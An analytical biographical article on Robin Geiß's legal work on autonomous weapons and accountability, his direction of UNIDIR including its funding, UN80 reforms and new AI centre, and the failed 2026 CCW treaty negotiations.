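Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that nobody could properly be held responsible for the acts of a fully autonomous weapon. A crime requires a guilty mind as well as an act, and a machine has no mind. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, has since raised the same concern about responsibility in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, where it says armies have used autonomous weapons heavily.

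Geiß replies that humans still decide to deploy the weapon, so their state can be held responsible for it. But he agrees with Human Rights Watch about much of the criminal law. He found gaps there too in his 2015 study, and in Geneva he said that the conceptual problems were greater for individuals than for states. Geiß and Human Rights Watch differ mainly on whether the gaps can be closed without a ban. Human Rights Watch holds that accountability should also deter and punish. Geiß's remedies for states do not fully answer this objection, because a state that pays compensation punishes no one. The endangerment offences he proposes might answer it if states agreed to create them.

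Other critics think he asks for too much. At the CCW meeting in 2018, some states said it was enough to apply existing IHL correctly, while others wanted a binding treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea were among those that opposed a ban, and 28 states supported one by November 2018. Geiß agrees with the first group that much of the law already exists, including common Article 1 and the rules on attribution, but disagrees that it is clear enough to apply. This is his stronger reply, because a duty of reasonable care can't restrain people until they know what it requires.

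### Later books and chapters

In 2016 Geiß, Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck and two other editors published *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* with Cambridge University Press. It has sections on human dignity, risk, and collective and individual responsibility. Not all the contributors shared his views. Neha Jain argued that a commander's knowledge of the risk could be enough for criminal liability, which would close part of the liability gap that Geiß wanted to fill with new offences.

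In the final chapter, *Present futures* (2016), Bhuta, Beck and Geiß point out that the whole debate is about weapons that do not exist yet, and that predictions about them are also attempts to influence what people do now. A frightening prediction can help a campaign for a ban, and a reassuring one can help people get used to the weapons. Their point also applies to Geiß's own warning in 2015 that autonomous weapons would revolutionize war.

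He then wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Paradigm Shift for the Law of Armed Conflict?* (2017) with Lahmann, a chapter in a handbook on remote warfare. They ask whether IHL, written for human beings, is suitable for machines at all. The law makes some allowance for mistakes soldiers may make out of fear or exhaustion, but it is not obvious that it should do the same for machines. Rauch thinks lawyers could apply a stricter standard to machines within existing IHL.

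Geiß and Lahmann also edited the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which extends the subject from weapons that choose their own targets to military uses of AI generally, including those where a person makes the decision but relies on AI recommendations. One chapter, *Employment of AI in Decisions on the Use of Force* (2024), warns that people may trust the AI too much, or that it may work too fast for them to monitor. It concludes that states must develop and deploy military AI "only with the utmost care", which is close to Geiß's argument about due diligence. The warning about trust also shows a weakness in the demand for human control, because a person who approves every AI recommendation has very little control.

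### Who took up the work

The fullest account of his influence is *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2021 case study by the University of Glasgow. The university wrote it for the Research Excellence Framework, where it claimed credit for the effects of his research. The framework is a national assessment that affects how much public funding British universities receive. Most of the case study's evidence is letters and invitations from people who had worked with him.

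The German Foreign Office invited Geiß to speak in Geneva and had him edit the statements from the meeting, which went to all 124 CCW member states in 2017. A former deputy head of the Office's arms control department credits him with informing the German position. Glasgow describes Germany as moving towards an outright ban, but Rauch, writing in 2020, lists it with France among the countries that preferred softer regulation. Germany had therefore not fully adopted the policy Geiß recommended in 2015.

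The university also says that his research provides the legal and ethical basis for requiring meaningful human control. He argued for such control, but the CCW experts were already discussing the idea a year before his study appeared.

Geiß joined the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of scientists that SWP had set up with the Foreign Office to support the UN talks. Its head of security policy wrote that he had "shaped the German and international discourse", and the University of Glasgow says that he helped the panel work out what human control requires in practice. He also served on the task force behind the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), which called for meaningful human control and cites his work twice.

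The ICRC's chief legal officer confirmed that Geiß's research had "informed the development of our ICRC positions" and had drawn attention to due diligence in the CCW debate. This testimony is valuable, though it comes from his former employer. The ICRC may also have influenced him, because in October 2014 it was already focusing on machines that make critical decisions. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, thanks him in a report as one of the experts who took part in its discussions in June 2020, which is more limited but more independent evidence of his role.

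In 2019 Geiß briefed a government committee that was reviewing the ethical guidelines of Norway's state pension fund, which manages about a trillion dollars. According to a University of Glasgow case study, the fund then revised the guidelines to prohibit investment in certain lethal autonomous weapons, and a member of its Council on Ethics wrote that Geiß's research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition. But the case study does not quote the new rule, and the guidelines it links to are dated 1 September 2019, the year the review began, so they are poor evidence of what the review changed. The briefing is credible, but the case study does not establish that the fund changed its rules because of it.

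## Directing UNIDIR since 2021

On 5 February 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced Geiß as the next director of UNIDIR. He succeeded Renata Dwan of Ireland in April 2021 and kept an affiliate professorship at Glasgow. He was still in office on 11 November 2026, when UNIDIR named him as director on the web page of its new AI centre.

### How the institute works

UNIDIR studies weapons, disarmament and international security, and its statute guarantees its autonomy. According to UNIDIR, the Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the institute's board. The director runs the institute under the board's general directives, raises its money and reports to the General Assembly every year.

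The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the UN Secretary-General, also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees. In that role, it reviews the institute's work plan and budget. As director, Geiß has a seat on the board that oversees him. In 2026 it had fifteen other members, including former ministers and ambassadors and the heads of research bodies in Beijing, Moscow and Stockholm.

UNIDIR publishes research, trains diplomats and brings governments together. It cannot make rules or bind states, so its influence depends on whether governments use its work. By the end of 2025, 21 states had used its method to check how they store and track their weapons and ammunition. Its research on small, armed, uncrewed boats led to a proposal to widen the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their arms imports and exports, but only states can adopt it. In *The Interview*,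 which Genève internationale published in his first year as director, Geiß described his role as a kind of "chief innovator" between the UN, companies and policymakers.

### Money and staff

UNIDIR has roughly doubled in size under Geiß. The 2021 figures come from his 2022 report to the General Assembly, and the 2025 figures come from his latest report, UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026).

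| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $6.5 million | $12.7 million |
| Spending | $6.9 million | $13.6 million |
| Donors | 26 | 44 |
| Full-time posts | 36 | 77 |
| Grant from the UN's regular budget | $280,700 (4% of income) | $786,442 (6% of income) |
| Contributions with no conditions on their use | 13% | 7% |
| Publications | 58 | 132 |
| Events | 78 | 175 |

Inflation explains part of the rise in income, but not the doubling of the staff. Voluntary contributions made up about 87 per cent of income in 2025. The rest came from the UN grant, other UN bodies, investments and small miscellaneous sums.

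The European Union and Germany each gave about $2 million, which together made up more than a third of voluntary funding. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave a little over $900,000. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than France, Russia, China or the United States did. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed, which helps UNIDIR present itself as impartial, but their combined share was only about 8 per cent. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States, twice what the country gave that year.

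In 2025, donors tied 44 per cent of their money tightly to particular purposes and another 49 per cent to broader programmes, leaving Geiß and the board about $910,000 to spend as they saw fit. The institute has therefore grown mainly in the areas donors wanted to fund, which limits in practice the autonomy its statute gives it.

### Budget cuts and the UN80 reforms

The UN has been short of money since 2025. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026) reports that the General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by 9 per cent and the number of posts by 21 per cent. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" because member states had not paid their dues.

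UNIDIR depends little on the regular budget, but its donors also became more cautious. Its income fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, and it covered the gap with money left over from earlier years. Geiß stopped creating new posts, shortened the contracts for vacant ones and allowed only essential travel. He left the deputy director post empty, and the institute moved some staff to cheaper cities.

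The UN grant mainly pays for the director and the executive officer, whose posts cost about $719,000 in 2025. The revised 2026 budget cuts the grant by a fifth, to about $629,000, which no longer covers both posts. Before the crisis, a UN review had concluded that the grant should also pay for five more senior posts, which would cost $1.3 million. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), Geiß suggested that 2026 was a bad year to ask for the extra money, and the trustees agreed.

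Voluntary funding then recovered. By mid-2026 UNIDIR had received $13.2 million from 36 donors, compared with $7.8 million from 21 donors a year earlier. The staff had grown to 81, and researchers on contractor agreements received a 5 per cent pay rise. But on cautious assumptions, Geiß's annual report projects income of $10.2 million against spending of $14.4 million for 2027.

The UN80 Initiative, Guterres's programme to make the UN more efficient, could change the institute more than the cuts. In September 2025 Guterres proposed merging UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs, the department of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks. He promised to respect the institute's research independence.

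Geiß and Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the Office, presented a milder plan to the board in June 2026. The two bodies would coordinate their planning, share some operational support and work together on communications. They would test this in 2026 and 2027 and move towards "a more integrated model" from 2028. The plan leaves UNIDIR's statute unchanged, and the board endorsed it while insisting on the institute's autonomy. The effect on that autonomy will depend on the form the integrated model takes, since an institute that plans its research with a Secretariat department may find it harder to criticize that department's work.

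### The Strategic Framework 2026–2030

Geiß launched a new five-year strategy in late 2025, when UNIDIR marked its forty-fifth anniversary. UNIDIR's *Strategic framework 2026–2030* names three "areas of excellence":

- **Arms control and disarmament.** This covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as the illicit spread of conventional arms.
- **Conflict prevention.** The work ranges from reducing misunderstandings between states to helping communities that live with violence. UNIDIR already studies why people join and leave armed groups, and surveyed more than 6,700 people for this in 2025.
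- **Governance of emerging technologies.** UNIDIR wants to turn technical developments into advice that policymakers can use, based on international law and ethics.

The framework also sets goals for partnerships, management, communications and funding. UNIDIR wants larger, longer-term and more flexible contributions and less reliance on any single donor. Its accounts show weaknesses in both areas. The five existing research programmes continue, along with separate projects on armed groups and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The framework mostly regroups existing work, but it makes technology, previously one of five programmes, one of three main themes.

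### AI conferences and the new centre

UNIDIR worked on human control of weapons from Geiß's first year. In 2021 it ran five online exercises in which 200 experts from more than 80 countries examined human control in decisions to use force. Delegations cited the results extensively in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

In 2025 UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. More than 500 people came to Geneva and another 6,000 followed online, its largest audience up to then. It also consulted governments in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East ahead of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of a series of international meetings outside the UN treaty talks. At the summit, UNIDIR proposed a framework for how companies that make military AI should behave.

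The second conference took place in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026, immediately after informal talks on military AI that the General Assembly had requested. It covered technical foundations, military and cyber uses, the views of governments and companies, and future rules. UNIDIR held the conference under its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which brings governments and companies together, and Microsoft co-sponsored it (UNIDIR, 2026). A conference on governing AI needs to include the companies that build it, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in the rules under discussion and also donates to UNIDIR.

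On 17 June UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which now includes all its work on AI and security. The centre has three pillars: "knowledge" for research, "dialogue" for meetings between groups that rarely talk to each other, and "action" for training, guidance and practical tools. UNIDIR manages the centre itself, and a council provides expert advice. A separate forum is open to governments, companies, universities and civil society groups.

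Giacomo Persi Paoli, then head of UNIDIR's security and technology programme, set out the centre's plans in *A new home for AI governance* (2026), a joint interview with Geiß published by UNIDIR. He named AI agents, the links between AI and cyber or biological threats, and proliferation as early research subjects. He also promised a glossary of AI security terms and guidance for national AI and defence strategies. In his view, the best methods for testing AI and managing its risks have often come from outside the security field, and the centre should bring those methods into the field.

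The centre partly continues existing work under a new name. In November 2026 all eight members of its team also belonged to the security and technology programme. At the launch, Geiß described the centre as consolidating and scaling up what UNIDIR already did.

### His public views as director

Geiß gave an overview of military technology at a seminar in Tokyo in May 2025. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security* summarizes his talk separately from the discussion that followed. He described three trends:

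1. **Machine warfare.** In a decade, drones have gone from crude devices to standard weapons. People still control most of them remotely, but armies want more autonomy because battlefields are complex. Geiß was most concerned about drones that choose and attack their own targets.
2. **AI in military decisions.** AI already advises commanders and could replace them in some decisions. He imagined drones and satellites sending data to a distant centre, where an AI system analyses it and decides whom to attack, with no human involved at any point.
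3. **The double use of technology.** States want to share the benefits of new technologies, yet some restrict exports to keep them from competitors, which makes agreement on common rules harder. He added that international law does not adequately protect civilian infrastructure such as power grids and public transport from these technologies.

Rules that cover only weapons may not address the second trend. In his example, an ordinary missile can carry out the attack, because the autonomy lies in the software that chose the target. His point about power grids continues his 2012 work with Lahmann, in which they argued that attackers should count a loss of function as damage.

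Speakers in the general discussion in Tokyo were more pessimistic about new rules. They thought the main obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons were political, because states do not trust each other to obey one. They also noted that non-binding rules can become influential if enough states support them. The institute's summary does not attribute these views to Geiß.

In the June 2026 interview, Geiß said he worried more about the combined effect of many uses of AI than about any single one. AI can speed up fighting, make sophisticated cyberattacks easier and spread more convincing disinformation, all of which can make a crisis harder to control. A government might, for example, have to judge a faked video and a real attack on its power supply within the same hour.

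Geiß thought there were plenty of AI initiatives but that they were not connected. Diplomats discuss AI separately under arms control, human rights, development and digital policy. He wanted better coordination, more expertise in governments that lack it and better-informed debate, but he said, "The goal is not a single, unified framework."

This is a realistic aim for an institute that can only advise and convene. It is also less than the ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons that he demanded as a professor. The two positions are compatible, since a state may want a treaty on one kind of weapon and loose coordination on everything else. On the AI centre's web page, he still asks, "are we going to let machines target and kill humans?" But states cannot settle that question through coordination if powerful ones disagree about the answer. As director, he also needs the cooperation of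 governments that oppose a ban, which probably explains some of the change in tone.

UNIDIR briefed members of the Security Council twice in 2025, at an informal meeting on the safe use of AI and in an open debate on maritime security. Geiß's annual report does not name who spoke for the institute.

### The treaty planned for 2026

Guterres wanted states to agree by 2026 on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. States did not meet this timetable, which Geiß had called ambitious but justified in Tokyo, given how fast the technology was developing.

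The CCW's group of government experts had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an "instrument", a deliberately vague word that could mean a treaty or a political declaration. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, describes growing support for a two-part approach in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and set limits on the rest.

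The experts argued at length over which weapons this would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states wanted to delete it, because a maker could otherwise claim that a weapon designed to wound people or destroy buildings fell outside the rules. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. They feared that without the word "identify", the rules might extend to ordinary guided missiles.

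Most states also came to accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It resembles Geiß's 2016 argument that a state must take more precautions as the risk increases, but it does not require a human to approve every attack, which he had demanded in 2015. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think IHL already implies such control. The United States considers it useful guidance for obeying the law but not a legal duty.

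In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Their statement left open whether the result should be binding. By the CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

All 128 parties had to agree, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The attempt failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to American opposition.

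The conference told the experts to keep drafting an instrument by consensus until 2028 and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

States that oppose a treaty still argue, as some did in 2018, that existing IHL is enough. An attack on civilians is illegal whether a soldier or a machine selects the target, so they would rather clarify how the existing rules apply and continue technical discussions. In 2026, several members of the Advisory Board made a related point about international law in general, saying that the main problem was states' failure to comply with it rather than gaps in the law.

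This argument is weaker against a treaty that spelled out what human control requires than against one that merely repeated IHL, since states still disagree over whether IHL requires such control at all. Opponents who want to clarify the law could do so in the experts' draft, but any one opponent can also block the draft.

Supporters of a treaty could pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly does not need consensus, and it adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, but they wrote before the conference failed. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere, at least at first. The treaty might still influence how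 other armies behave, though some states have withdrawn from the mine treaty.
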